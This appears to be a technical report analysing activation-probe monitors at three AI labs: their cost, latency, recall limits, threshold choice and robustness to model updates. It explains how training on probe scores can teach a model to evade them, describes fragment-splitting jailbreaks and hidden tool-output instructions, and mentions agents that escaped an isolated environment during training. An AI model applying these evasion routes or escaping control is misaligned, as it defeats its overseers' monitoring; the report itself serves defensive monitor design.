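| Original probe on labelled statements | Refitted probe on labelled statements | Refitted probe on tempting transcripts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still works | Works | Lower than before | The model's state changed |
| Works badly | Works | Same as before | The representation moved |
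| Works badly | Works | Lower than before | Both changed |
| Works badly | Works badly | Not informative | The probe can no longer measure this state at this layer |

If a probe no longer separates known lies from known truths, a score near zero doesn't show that the model has become honest.

Random directions show how much scores drift by chance. If the probe's score changes by 0.3 between two checkpoints, and 200 of 1,000 random directions change by at least as much on the same scale, the change is unremarkable. An auditor who tries several layers or questions and keeps the best probe should select the best random direction in the same way, since the best of 1,000 random directions did so well on the sleeper agents. Probes fitted to randomly shuffled labels are another useful control, because their directions reflect real differences between the texts.

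Checking many checkpoints also creates false alarms. If each of 50 independent checkpoints had a 1% chance of a false alarm, an auditor would see at least one about 40% of the time. Neighbouring checkpoints are usually similar, so the real figure would be lower. A change that persists over several checkpoints is more convincing than a single jump, and auditors can then use steering to test whether the change affects behaviour.

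With fixed transcripts, a later checkpoint processes text that it might never have written, and its activations may reflect how improbable that text is for it. The auditor therefore also needs new conversations from each checkpoint, even though the text then changes along with the model. The audit also can't solve the labelling problem. If the labelled statements contain only role-played lies, the probe will measure role-play even if it is refitted 50 times.

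### Using a probe's score as a reward

A developer who trusts a deception probe might want to train the model to lower its score. In reinforcement learning, this could take the form:

reward = task reward − λp

Here p is the probe's score and λ is the weight given to that score. The model can increase its reward just as much by deceiving in ways the probe doesn't detect as by deceiving less.

A more direct method is to add the probe's score to the training loss, so that training changes the activations to lower the score. For a linear probe, w·x + b falls fastest when x moves in the opposite direction to w. Suppose a deception probe has the weights and constant from the first section's toy example, w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1, and a deceptive answer produces the activation (1.5, 0.2, 0.8), which the probe scores at 0.90. Subtracting 0.6w changes the activation to (0.3, 0.8, 0.5) and lowers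 the score to 0.28. The components of the activation at right angles to w stay the same, so the rest of the model may still be able to use any other information they contain about the deception.

Reinforcement learning applies this pressure less directly, because it makes low-scoring answers more likely instead of optimizing the activations themselves. It can still teach a model to evade a probe. McKenzie and colleagues' probe gave a request about a signal jammer a low score because of the words "research" and "purposes". A model rewarded for low scores could learn to use such words.

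Either way, a low score is weaker evidence of honesty after training on the probe. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is deceptive. Before training on the probe, 10% of deceptive models and 90% of honest ones would get a low score, so a low score would reduce the auditor's estimate to 2.7%. After training, perhaps 80% of deceptive models and 95% of honest ones would get a low score, which would reduce the estimate only to 17%. The model may have improved, but the auditor needs other evidence to find out.

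The labs' statements on this subject mostly concern written reasoning. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic refers to a "practice of refraining from training on the model's chain of thought". OpenAI is fairly confident that grading put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought, and is looking for training methods that encourage monitorability without giving the model a reason to hide things. The same argument applies to probes, but neither statement is a commitment about probe scores.

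Google DeepMind's researchers are more open to using deception detectors in training. Smith and colleagues list two possible uses there, lowering the rate of deception and helping AI systems that debate each other expose false claims. They present these as options if a detector works, and don't describe Google using one to train Gemini.

A probe score can also influence training without appearing in the reward. OpenAI penalises cheating and unauthorised actions during Astra's training. Its internal monitoring system, described in August 2026, uses activation classifiers to flag possible problems in training runs, but OpenAI doesn't say that these classifiers contribute to the penalties. If their flags did decide which actions were penalised, the model would in effect be trained against the classifiers. Choosing between checkpoints by their probe scores has a similar but much weaker effect,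 because it selects among a few models instead of adjusting one model thousands of times.

A developer who trains on a probe anyway could keep other probes, fitted to different examples and layers, only for auditing. If scores fall on the training probe but not on the others, the model has probably learned to evade the training probe. If scores fall on all of them, real improvement is more likely, although a model that evades one probe may also evade others that read similar directions.

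## The cost and latency arguments, worked through

Compute matters much more to a company that screens every conversation than to an auditor who runs a probe over a few thousand transcripts, because any extra work per token is repeated across all the company's traffic. A probe by itself adds almost no compute or delay, which is the argument for using probes on live traffic, but the rest of the monitoring system accounts for most of both.

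### Operations per token

A linear probe multiplies each number it reads by a weight and adds the product to a running total, which takes two operations per number. If it reads L layers with d numbers in each, it needs about 2Ld operations per token. A language model with N parameters uses each parameter about once per token, for one multiplication and one addition, so it needs about 2N operations per token.

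The *Constitutional Classifiers++* paper applies these formulas to Google's open Gemma 3 models. It assumes that the 27-billion-parameter version has 46 layers of width 4,096, and compares a probe on all of them with a separate 4-billion-parameter model:

probe: 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

separate model: 2 × 4 billion = 8 billion operations per token

The separate model needs about 21,000 times as many operations as the probe. However, the paper has the wrong dimensions for Gemma 3 27B. Google's released configuration lists 62 layers of width 5,376. A rough rule for standard language models, 12d² parameters per layer of width d, gives about 9 billion parameters for the paper's dimensions and 21.5 billion for Google's, which is closer to the model's 27 billion. With Google's dimensions, the probe needs 667,000 operations and the ratio falls to about 12,000, which doesn't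 change the conclusion.

The 2N formula leaves out the compute needed to compare each token with earlier ones. That compute grows with the length of the conversation, so the formula understates how much a second model uses on long chats.

A nonlinear probe can also need very little compute. The probe Google selected passes one layer's activations through two small layers of 100 units and then through ten heads, each with two learned vectors. On a model of width 5,376, that takes about 2 × (100 × 5,376 + 100 × 100 + 20 × 100) ≈ 1.1 million operations per token. This is more than the linear probe needs for all 62 layers, but about one 7,000th of what the 4-billion-parameter model needs. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of their probes at less than one 10,000th that of the language models they tested.

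These ratios compare one monitor with another, but the developer pays for the whole service. Gemma 3 27B needs about 54 billion operations per token. The probe adds about 0.001% to that and the separate model adds 15%, so replacing the separate model with even the smallest probe saves at most 15% of Gemma's own compute. The same separate model would add only 1% to a model that uses 400 billion parameters per token. Probes therefore save the most when the alternative is a monitoring model that is large relative to the model it monitors. Anthropic had reason to want a large monitoring model, because its first-generation classifiers became more robust as they got larger.

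### The second stage sets the bill

Anthropic's 2025 formula for the cost of a cascade can be written as:

cost = c₁ + e·c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and e is the escalation rate. The table sets c₂ to 1.

| First stage | c₁ | e | Total cost | First stage's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Model a third the size of the second | 0.33 | 10% | 0.43 | 77% |
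| Probe | almost 0 | 10% | 0.10 | almost 0% |
| Probe | almost 0 | 5.5% | 0.055 | almost 0% |
| Probe | almost 0 | 43% | 0.43 | almost 0% |

The second row is Anthropic's cascade of two language models, and the last row is the break-even point. A probe could escalate 43% of traffic, more than four times as much as the small model did, before the cascade cost more than the one it replaced. A developer can therefore accept a much cruder filter if it is nearly free. Almost all the cost then comes from escalated traffic, so halving the escalation rate nearly halves the bill, and making the filter cheaper saves almost nothing.

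Anthropic's published costs fit the formula, with one exception. With the first-generation system at 100, the two-model cascade's cost of 27.8 implies that running the second-stage classifier on everything would cost 27.8 / 0.433 ≈ 64. The production system's cost of 3.5 implies the same figure, 3.5 / 0.055 ≈ 64. But the paper also reports that the updated second-stage classifier cut the old exchange classifier's cost of 150 by a factor of three, which would put it at 50 and the production system at 2.75. The factor of three may be rounded, or it may leave out some of the cost of running the system.

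The original system's overhead was 23.7%, and 3.5% of that is about 0.8%, close to Anthropic's advertised "roughly 1%". The match is partly luck, because the 23.7% was calculated from list prices for a system guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the 1% is for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0. If the 1% is right and 5.5% of that traffic is escalated, the second-stage classifier costs about 18% as much as the guarded model on the exchanges it reads. Escalating 20% of traffic would then raise the overhead to 3.6%.

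Length is one of several things that could push the rate up, because the cost depends on the share of tokens that the probe escalates, not the share of exchanges. If escalated exchanges are three times as long as average, 5.5% of exchanges contain 16.5% of the tokens, and the second stage costs three times as much as in the simple calculation. This is a real possibility for probes that take a maximum over the text.

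Monitoring for more subjects also raises the escalation rate. Six probes for six kinds of misuse still take almost no compute to run, but if each escalates a different 3% of traffic, the second stage has to process 18%. The later stages can add substantial overhead even when activation classifiers run first, as in OpenAI's internal monitoring, where the overhead is roughly 20%.

A developer with a fixed budget may find that no pair of thresholds matches it exactly. Kramár and colleagues note that if one pair escalates 4% of prompts and another escalates 8%, choosing between them with equal probability for each prompt escalates 6% on average, with an error rate halfway between the two. They warn against this for misuse monitoring, because an attacker can resend a prompt until it gets the more lenient treatment. They also show that the cascade with the lowest error never needs randomisation.

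### Who has to wait

A language model first reads the whole prompt, then writes its answer one token at a time. A monitor can delay the start of the answer or the text that follows.

Probes have little advantage over a small separate classifier in time to first token. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note that such a classifier can read the prompt in parallel with the guarded model and, because it is smaller, need not delay the first token. The slower methods in their study were the suffix probe and the retrained last layer, because both add a question that the guarded model has to process.

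A separate classifier can't start on a token of the answer until the guarded model has written it, so it is always at least one processing step behind. In practice, it reads tokens in batches. Suppose the model writes 50 tokens per second, and the classifier reads batches of 25 and takes 0.1 seconds over each. Each batch takes 0.5 seconds to write, so the classifier scores its first token about 0.6 seconds after the model starts writing it. The developer can hold back the text for that long, or let the user see up to 30 tokens before the system reacts.

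A probe needs no separate reading step, because the model computes the activations for the token it has just written while computing the next one. The probe can therefore score each token 0.02 seconds after it is written. Smoothing adds a little delay, and in the earlier moving-average example the score passes the threshold on the second harmful token. These times are illustrative, because Anthropic's and Google's papers on their production probes report compute and error rates but no measured delays.

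The second stage is slower, partly because it has no earlier computation to reuse. A classifier that follows a conversation from the beginning can keep its computation in memory, but one called in halfway through a 20,000-token exchange has to read all the preceding text first. If that takes one second and the probe escalates 5.5% of exchanges, the average delay is 0.055 seconds. That average is misleading because the escalated exchanges are each delayed by a full second and the others not at all.

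If escalations were independent, about 68% of users would have at least one escalation over 20 exchanges. They almost certainly aren't independent, since a biologist may trigger the probe repeatedly while most users never do. Users will notice an escalation only if the system holds back text during the check, as OpenAI's does.

When a model acts as an agent, using tools over many steps, a monitor needs to react before the model takes a harmful action. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built about 6,200 transcripts to test whether monitors do this. In one, a user splits a phishing attack into innocent-looking requests. The agent drafts the phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The researchers credit a monitor only if its first flag falls between messages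 25 and 68. A flag at message 71 would correctly identify the attack, but too late to stop the data from being sent.

This "harm window" had a median length of ten messages when the user split up a harmful request, but only two when the harmful instruction was hidden in an email or other outside material. A monitor that needs several messages to detect harm would usually miss the second kind of attack. Probes should be well suited to short windows, but Pramod and colleagues tested only monitors that read text, so their results don't show whether a probe would detect the harm in time.

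### Costs that the per-token figure leaves out

Some of the missing costs apply to any trained monitor. Anthropic trained its production probe on the same synthetic exchanges as its external classifiers, so it still had to produce that data. Testing is another such cost. At an assumed $2 an hour, the 700,000 GPU hours that OpenAI spent searching for jailbreaks would cost $1.4 million, whether the monitors read text or activations.

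Retraining is mainly a burden for probes, because each guarded model needs its own probe. To fit one, a developer has to run the guarded model over the training set. For 100,000 exchanges of 2,000 tokens each, Gemma 3 27B would need 200 million × 54 billion ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁹ operations. Fine-tuning the separate 4-billion-parameter model on the same texts would take less than half as many, even though training a model on a token takes about three times as many operations as having it read the token.

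The probe saves about 8 billion operations on each token that the separate model would otherwise read, so it still makes up for this computation after only about 1.35 billion tokens. At 20,000 tokens per exchange, roughly the average in Anthropic's 2025 sample of Claude.ai traffic, that is fewer than 70,000 exchanges. A popular chat service reaches that number almost immediately. A company that offers hundreds of specialised models, each with a few users, might never reach it, and might prefer one text classifier for all of them.

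Researchers' time is harder to measure. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving activations to disk, which lets a team try many probe designs without rerunning the language model. This also let them evaluate probes on ordinary processors. Anthropic recomputes activations instead, because its probe reads every layer, and saving all the layers of a 62-layer model takes 62 times as much storage as saving one. Its probe is therefore harder to experiment with than a less accurate one that reads a single layer. Long prompts add to the work. Besides the 22-fold increase in training cost, they required Google's team to write its own data-loading system, which improved its use of the chips about fivefold.

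The developer also has to change the software that serves the model. A linear probe that reads every layer computes a weighted sum with one part per layer. The server can add each part as the layer finishes and keep only a running total instead of all the activations, which makes the probe easier to add. Only whoever runs the model can do this. A business that rents access to Claude or GPT receives only text, so it can't build its own probe for those models.

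Human review costs far more than computation. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each flag, a system that flags 0.05% of exchanges creates about 17 hours of work per million. Pramod and colleagues compare monitors at a false positive rate of up to 10%, which would create up to about 3,300 hours of work for the same traffic. That rate is reasonable for comparing methods, but no company could have people review so many ordinary conversations.

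The largest cost these arguments leave out is probably that of wrongly refusing users. Anthropic's production system costs much less to run than the two-model cascade it replaced, but it refuses about 140 more exchanges per million. If serving an exchange costs five cents, the saving is (27.8% − 3.5%) × 23.7% ≈ 5.8% of that, or about $2,900 per million exchanges. That is about $20 for each extra refusal, so even this small number of refusals would outweigh the saving if they cost Anthropic more than $20 each, on average, in lost business. Some of the extra refusals may be correct, and the two refusal rates may come from different traffic, so this is not an estimate of Anthropic's actual losses.

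### When a second model is worth its price

A second model is most clearly worth using to check a probe's flags. Anthropic's probe escalates about 55,000 exchanges per million, and the complete system refuses about 500. If each exchange costs five cents, a 1% overhead adds $500 per million exchanges, so the second stage prevents about 54,500 refusals for less than one cent each. Anthropic could instead raise the probe's threshold until it flagged only 500 exchanges per million, but at the same refusal rate, the probe alone stops fewer attacks than the two classifiers together.

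Running a second model on everything is harder to justify when a probe is available. A very small model uses little compute, but the separate models that beat the moving-average probe in Anthropic's 2025 study needed at least 9% of the guarded model's compute. A cascade can reduce this substantial overhead by sending those models only the suspicious cases.

Newer monitors for agents can cost much more than these percentages, because they judge the same conversation many times. One of the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested rereads the whole conversation so far after every message. For 70 messages of 300 tokens each, reading the conversation once takes 21,000 tokens, while rereading it after each message takes about 745,000, or 35 times as many. Keeping earlier computation in memory avoids most of the repetition, but the monitor still has to write a new verdict each time. Another monitor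 makes two calls for each of the agent's messages, one to pick out relevant quotations and one to judge them. The researchers also averaged several verdicts for each score, which multiplies the number of calls again.

The extra reading didn't solve the timing problem. The best monitors reached AUROCs of 0.95 on split-up requests and 0.99 on hidden instructions, but all 17 configurations were poor at flagging split-up requests within the harm window. On hidden instructions, monitors that assessed the agent's actions did well, while those that assessed the content of the conversation scored 0.52, barely better than guessing. A developer would therefore do better to decide what the second model should assess before paying to run it more often.

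A second model also makes sense when the rules change often. A developer can give a prompted model a new policy in plain language and use it the same day, whereas a probe needs new labelled examples and retraining. The probe can still reduce the cost by filtering which conversations the model reads, if the new rules cover subjects the probe already detects. Otherwise, the model has to read a larger share of the traffic until the developer has trained a new probe.

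## How the three labs' systems compare and what they assume

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all use activations to choose which conversations a language model should check. The table compares Anthropic's production system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe and cascade that Google DeepMind tested on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. Google's production design may differ from the one it tested.

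| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of probe | Linear, reads every layer | Small neural network with attention, reads one middle layer | Not published |
| What it monitors | Prompt and answer | Prompt only | Prompt and answer |
| Domain | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyber attacks | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity |
| What triggers the second stage | A probe score above a threshold | A probe score between two thresholds | A flag from any activation or text classifier |
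| Who decides | Probe and external classifier together | The probe for extreme scores, a prompted Gemini model for the rest | A language model trained to apply OpenAI's policy |
| What the lab has published | Design, escalation and refusal rates on live traffic, results of human attacks | Design, error rates on test sets | Purpose of the classifiers, recall of the whole monitor |

The systems differ most in how much influence the probe has. Google's probe can flag a prompt by itself. Anthropic's has a weight of 0.55 in the final score, and OpenAI's can only pause an answer or refer a conversation to another model.

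### Did the labs arrive at this design independently?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind published papers with similar designs in the same month, and both built on the same earlier work. Kramár and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 study of monitors that need little compute, use its moving-average probe as a baseline, and took the rolling means in their selected probe from McKenzie and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues describe their softmax-weighted loss as closely related to McKenzie's softmax probe. Kramár and colleagues trace the cascade to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, in which a first check that needed little compute rejected most of the negative examples.

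Google DeepMind and Anthropic seem to have worked separately on the final versions of their systems. Kramár and colleagues call *Constitutional Classifiers++* "concurrent work", and each team solved a problem the other didn't address. Google DeepMind worked out how to handle very long prompts, and Anthropic worked out how to score answers before they are complete.

OpenAI had a cascade first, since its 2025 topic filter came before both papers. Cunningham and colleagues cite the filter and note that their first stage looks for jailbreak attempts instead of topics. OpenAI added activation classifiers in July 2026, six months after the papers came out, so its engineers could have read both.

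The labs' agreement is therefore weaker evidence for the design than three separate discoveries would be. The 2025 studies trained their probes on synthetic text and didn't test them against adaptive attackers. Any weakness those methods didn't reveal could have carried over to all three systems.

### Can a small classifier read harm from activations?

All three systems assume that the guarded model represents harm in a form that a small classifier can detect. Some of the best independent evidence for this comes from Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* They gave harmful requests to open models that write out their reasoning, and tried to predict from the reasoning whether the final answer would be a refusal or harmful help. They compared a probe, a logistic regression on the activation at the end of a sentence of reasoning, with monitors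 that used the text of the reasoning.

On three sets of harmful requests, the probe achieved F1 scores of 69, 71 and 74 with a 7-billion-parameter model. (F1 combines the share of predicted refusals that were correct with the share of actual refusals that the monitor found; 100 is perfect.) The best text monitors scored 52, 52 and 65. In a smaller test, the probe, trained on 100 examples, beat both GPT-4.1 and seven computer science graduate students. Students who had studied the training examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they had picked up irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning. The probe could also make useful predictions early, for example after 20 sentences of reasoning with 50 still to come.

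The probe's advantage was less consistent on other models. When Chan and colleagues used a measure that covers all thresholds, a text classifier that judged the reasoning paragraph by paragraph matched the probe on one model and beat it on another. Every request in the study was harmful, so the probe was predicting whether the model would comply. A misuse monitor instead has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

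Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a model computes its activations from the text, so they contain no information about the outcome that isn't already in the full text. A probe's advantage over a text monitor is that the model has already interpreted the text. A probe might therefore detect disguised content that a smaller classifier misses, but it also depends on how far the model has got in interpreting the text.

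In one attack that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the attacker splits a harmful question into fragments, hides them in separate functions of a program, and asks the model to put them together and answer. The researchers found that such attacks often become detectable only when the model starts responding, because it then has to reassemble the question. Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems monitor the answer as well as the prompt, so they have a second chance to detect the attack. A probe that reads only the prompt, like the one in Google's study, has to detect the harmful question from its fragments.

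### Does the training data resemble real traffic?

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* describes the training data for probes as "almost always synthetic". With the open model Gemma-3-27B, cutting the synthetic training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered the AUROC of probes for high-stakes and harmful text by only a few hundredths, but lowered it by up to 0.21 for probes in a third category, "instruction". The three categories ranked the same by loss in AUROC when the probes were trained on real examples. A developer therefore can't assume that a training set large enough for one kind of probe will be large enough for another.

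A probe can fail even on data that looks closely related to its training set. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a standard probe trained on one set of mathematics problems had an AUROC of only 0.63 on another set, even with the same language model. Google's linear probe is an extreme example. It was trained on short prompts and missed 99% of attacks in very long ones.

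Small numerical differences between training and use matter much less. Chips round numbers differently depending on the precision and on how many conversations they process together. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes under one configuration and tested them under others. The number of verdicts that changed was two to nine times the number implied by the change in overall accuracy, because some verdicts became right while others became wrong. But the changes went equally in both directions and did not alter the ranking of examples.

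The labs have partly addressed the problem of unfamiliar data. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on ordinary traffic from one Google product and tested them on coding requests from another. Anthropic ran its system on a month of live traffic before relying on its refusal rate. Cunningham and colleagues still say that training data more representative of production traffic could help.

Developers can learn far more from live traffic about false alarms than about misses. They can read the flagged conversations and count the harmless ones, but the missed attacks are scattered among millions of conversations that were not flagged for review.

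### The most that a cascade can catch

Misses at the first stage set a limit on the whole system. Suppose the first stage escalates a share a of harmful exchanges, and the second stage catches a share b of those it receives. In a strict cascade, where the system blocks only exchanges that the second stage has checked:

recall = a × b

Since b can't exceed 1, recall can't exceed a, however good the second stage is.

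The same formula gives a minimum for the share of high-risk cases that OpenAI's unpublished first stage escalated. OpenAI's monitor caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases in its test, so if the second-stage model makes every decision to block, the first stage must have escalated at least 94.8% of them. For cybersecurity, the minimum is 80.6%. The first stage may have missed the other 19.4%, or it may have escalated them all and the second stage misjudged them. Which stage OpenAI would need to improve depends on which of these happened.

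On Sol and Terra, OpenAI raises the limit by escalating a conversation if either an activation classifier or a text classifier flags it:

a = share flagged from activations + share flagged from text − share flagged from both

The limit still applies, but to the two types of classifier combined, so the gain depends on how often one catches what the other misses.

Google's two thresholds work differently. Let u be the share of harmful prompts that score above the upper threshold and m the share that score between the two:

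recall = u + m × b

Suppose that out of 100 harmful prompts, 40 score above the probe's upper threshold, 50 fall between the two thresholds and 10 score below the lower one. If the second model catches 90% of the prompts it receives, Google's design catches 40 + 45 = 85. A strict cascade would send all 90 prompts above the lower threshold to the second model and catch 81. Both designs miss the 10 lowest-scoring prompts, so neither can catch more than 90. Google's design catches more because it flags the highest-scoring prompts without sending them to the second model, but this also means the second model can't correct false alarms among them.

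Anthropic's design has the same kind of limit. Averaging the two scores lets a high probe score outweigh a low score from the external classifier, but only for exchanges the probe has escalated. Because the probe scores the exchange repeatedly as Claude writes, a harmful exchange has many chances to cross the threshold.

OpenAI has since added a random check to the system that monitors its own agents. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, a report on an OpenAI post of 29 October 2026, activation probes are the first of four layers, and OpenAI also sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity the probes don't flag. This barely raises the limit on how many problems the later layers can catch. If the probes flag 80% of problems, the random check adds 5% of the remaining 20%, for a total of 81%.

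The random check is much more useful for measuring what the probes miss. If reviewers find three real problems in the 5% sample, the probes have probably missed about 60. With so few cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 175. The estimate will also be too low if reviewers overlook problems. Still, the other published designs have no such check, and a developer could add one to a misuse monitor with a predictable amount of extra review.

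OpenAI sends some of its most sensitive work, including frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal use of Codex, straight to the second layer without filtering it through the probes. NDTV Profit attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes, which probably means that they flagged so much of this activity that filtering saved little. An AI reviewer now examines all of it, so probe misses no longer limit what OpenAI can catch there.

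OpenAI also replayed its records of the Hugging Face incident through the expanded system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before they had broken into Hugging Face. That result covers all the layers together, so it doesn't show how much the probes contributed.

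### Can probes keep up with changing models?

Updating a model changes the activations that its probe reads. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* reports that probes largely still work after quantisation, but often become unreliable after developers fine-tune a small set of added weights. In many cases, the model still represents the property that the probe detects, but along a different direction, so refitting the probe can make it work again. Developers can sometimes avoid collecting new labels by running the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models and learning how to convert one set of activations into the other.

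In one set of tests, that method repaired all 111 of the damaged probes to which it applied. But a repair counted as a success if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or raised the AUROC above 0.70, which would be far too low for a live monitor.

AUROC can also fail to reflect the damage. Suppose a probe's scores for harmless and harmful exchanges follow bell curves with averages of 0 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 3.09 gives a false positive rate of 0.1% and catches 82% of harmful exchanges. The table shows the effect of an update that shifts every score by the same amount.

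| Shift in all scores | AUROC | False positive rate | Harmful exchanges caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 0.1% | 82% |
| Up by 1 | 0.998 | 1.8% | 97% |
| Down by 1 | 0.998 | 0.01% or less | 46% |

AUROC stays the same in both cases because the order of the scores doesn't change. But the false positive rate rises eighteenfold in one case, and the probe loses almost half of its detections in the other.

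*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found this problem in practice. A check on how well the probe ranked examples missed most of the damaging updates. A general check for changes in the data caught most of them but also flagged about half of the harmless updates. The best approach was to run a trusted set of harmless prompts through the updated model and measure the false positive rate at the threshold already in use.

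Refitting works only if the new model still represents the property in a way a probe can read. Experiments have shown that models can learn to evade probes when training rewards evasion, and using probe scores as rewards would do so directly. Ordinary training creates much less pressure to evade probes, but developers can't assume it creates none.

### Does a probe read states or words?

A probe might also learn to detect alarming vocabulary and would then have little advantage over a word filter. *The Illusion of Intent* tested probes for malicious intent by removing the words that best predicted the label. The probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 across several language models.

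The paper concludes that the probes relied on surface cues, which seems right, but its description of them as "sophisticated keyword counters" doesn't fully explain the result. Without the keywords, a probe that only counted them would have an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than chance. An AUROC below 0.10 means that the probe scored harmless prompts above malicious ones more than nine times in ten, so it was still responding strongly to something in the text. Perhaps removing the words made the malicious prompts look blander than the harmless ones. The paper also compares malicious and harmless prompts that share the same vocabulary, which is a fairer test because it leaves the text intact.

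Measurements of evaluation awareness may have a similar flaw. Tests often have a standard format, such as a question followed by lettered answers, while real users write more freely. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* partly separated a prompt's format from its purpose, and found that linear probes responded overwhelmingly to the format of benchmarks and didn't generalise to free-form prompts. This makes a high probe score weaker evidence that a model thinks it is being tested. It doesn't overturn Anthropic's finding that suppressing representations of evaluation awareness makes Claude behave worse, because steering tests their effect on behaviour.

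There is also evidence that probes detect more than words. Kramár and colleagues cite Youstra and colleagues (2025), who found that probes defended against requests written in cipher better than language models did. A cipher hides the alarming words, so those probes must have used information that the model had computed from the text.

Gao's comparison suggests that probes usually rely partly on the words in a text and partly on other information in the activations. On a set of high-stakes texts, a classifier that used only words had an AUROC of 0.940, compared with 0.945 for the activation probe. At a strict threshold, the word classifier caught 38% of high-stakes cases, the probe caught 50%, and the two combined caught 64%. The activations therefore added little to the overall ranking but helped at the strict threshold, which matters most for an alarm.

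The question matters most for states that leave no trace in the text, such as deliberate underperformance that a model never mentions, because a probe that relies on words would miss them.

### A good score and a bad alarm

AUROC, the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a monitor uses only one. Suppose a test has 100 harmless cases, and every harmful case scores above 92 of them and below the other eight. The AUROC is 0.92, but any threshold low enough to catch a harmful case would also flag those eight harmless ones. If the developer can accept at most five false alarms per 100 harmless cases, the threshold has to be set above the score of every harmful case, and the monitor misses them all.

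Gao found a real example when testing whether an AI agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in the output of a tool. The probe read the agent's activations just after the agent received that output and before its next action. Its AUROC was 0.922, but with a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. For other monitors in the same test, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 19% to 20%, probably because the test cases differed from those Gao used to set the thresholds.

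Optimising a probe for AUROC can make it a worse alarm. In an exploratory test on predicting refusals, Gao trained a probe only for performance at low false positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% false-positive setting it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt at the 5% setting failed, so this isn't yet a reliable way to train better monitors.

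False alarms also add up when a monitor checks the same task repeatedly. If each check has a 5% false alarm rate and the checks are independent, a harmless task checked ten times has a 40% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. The developer therefore has to decide whether its limit on false alarms applies to each exchange, each conversation or each user.

Gao also calculates how many harmless examples a developer needs to set a threshold with confidence. Suppose the developer uses the highest score among n independent harmless examples as the threshold. To be 95% confident that the true false positive rate is no higher than r:

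n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r)

Showing with 95% confidence that a probe's false positive rate is below 5% requires at least 59 harmless examples with no false positives, and showing that it is below 0.1% requires 2,995. Google's test set of harmless multi-turn security conversations probably contained 61, which is too few to support a claim about the very low rates that live monitoring needs.

The study has several limits. Its agent was a 7-billion-parameter model, much less capable than the ones the labs protect, and the test with hidden instructions covered only one type of attack. Gao grouped ten attempts at each task and counted a false alarm if the monitor flagged any safe attempt in the group, which is stricter than judging each attempt separately. The thresholds were also set cautiously. On the high-stakes texts, the combined monitor flagged only 0.7% of harmless cases, although the limit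 was 5%, so a looser threshold might have caught more than 64% of the harmful ones. Gao claims only that a high AUROC can't show that probes work as alarms, not that they generally fail.

By this standard, Anthropic has the best evidence of the three labs, because it measured refusals on live traffic at the threshold it intended to use and paid people to attack the complete system. Google reports both false positives and false negatives at fixed thresholds, but only on test sets. OpenAI reports recall without a false positive rate, and any monitor can reach 100% recall by flagging everything.

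### Would similar systems fail together?

Several layers protect a system much better when they make different mistakes, and the labs have designed for this to different degrees. Anthropic found that its probe and external classifier made less similar mistakes than two external classifiers did. OpenAI trains Sol to refuse biological misuse separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate our safeguards". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that multiple layers reduce its dependence on any single safeguard. The cascade Google tested has less variety, because the probe reads the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and the second stage is the same model with a prompt. If Flash misreads a disguised request, both stages could miss it. But the cascade did better than either stage alone, so they didn't always fail together.

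The UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol provide the clearest evidence that different layers can fail at once. In every round, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks, which had to get past the model's own refusals as well as the monitor. According to OpenAI, the jailbreaks often took only hours to develop and appeared to preserve the model's hacking ability. The testers had help that real attackers wouldn't have, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the second-stage model's reasoning and live feedback from the classifiers. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. These results don't show whether the layers shared a weakness or the testers found a separate way past each one.

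It is less clear whether an attack on one lab's probe would work on another's. *Relative Representations* gives some reason to think it might. Its method describes each activation by its similarity to the activations for a fixed set of reference texts, which lets a probe trained on one language model work on another. If different models organise information similarly enough for a probe to transfer, some ways of fooling it may transfer too. But Anthropic's and Google's probes read different layers, cover different subjects and combine scores differently, so an attack would have to work despite all these differences.

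Weaknesses shared across companies have a different effect from those shared within one system, because an attacker who needs help from only one model benefits when the companies' monitors fail independently. If each of three monitors has a 10% chance of missing a particular attack, the chance that at least one misses it is 27% when their failures are independent, but only 10% when they always fail together. But an attacker who discovered a shared weakness could exploit all three models at once, and users would have no safer service to switch to while the companies repaired their systems.

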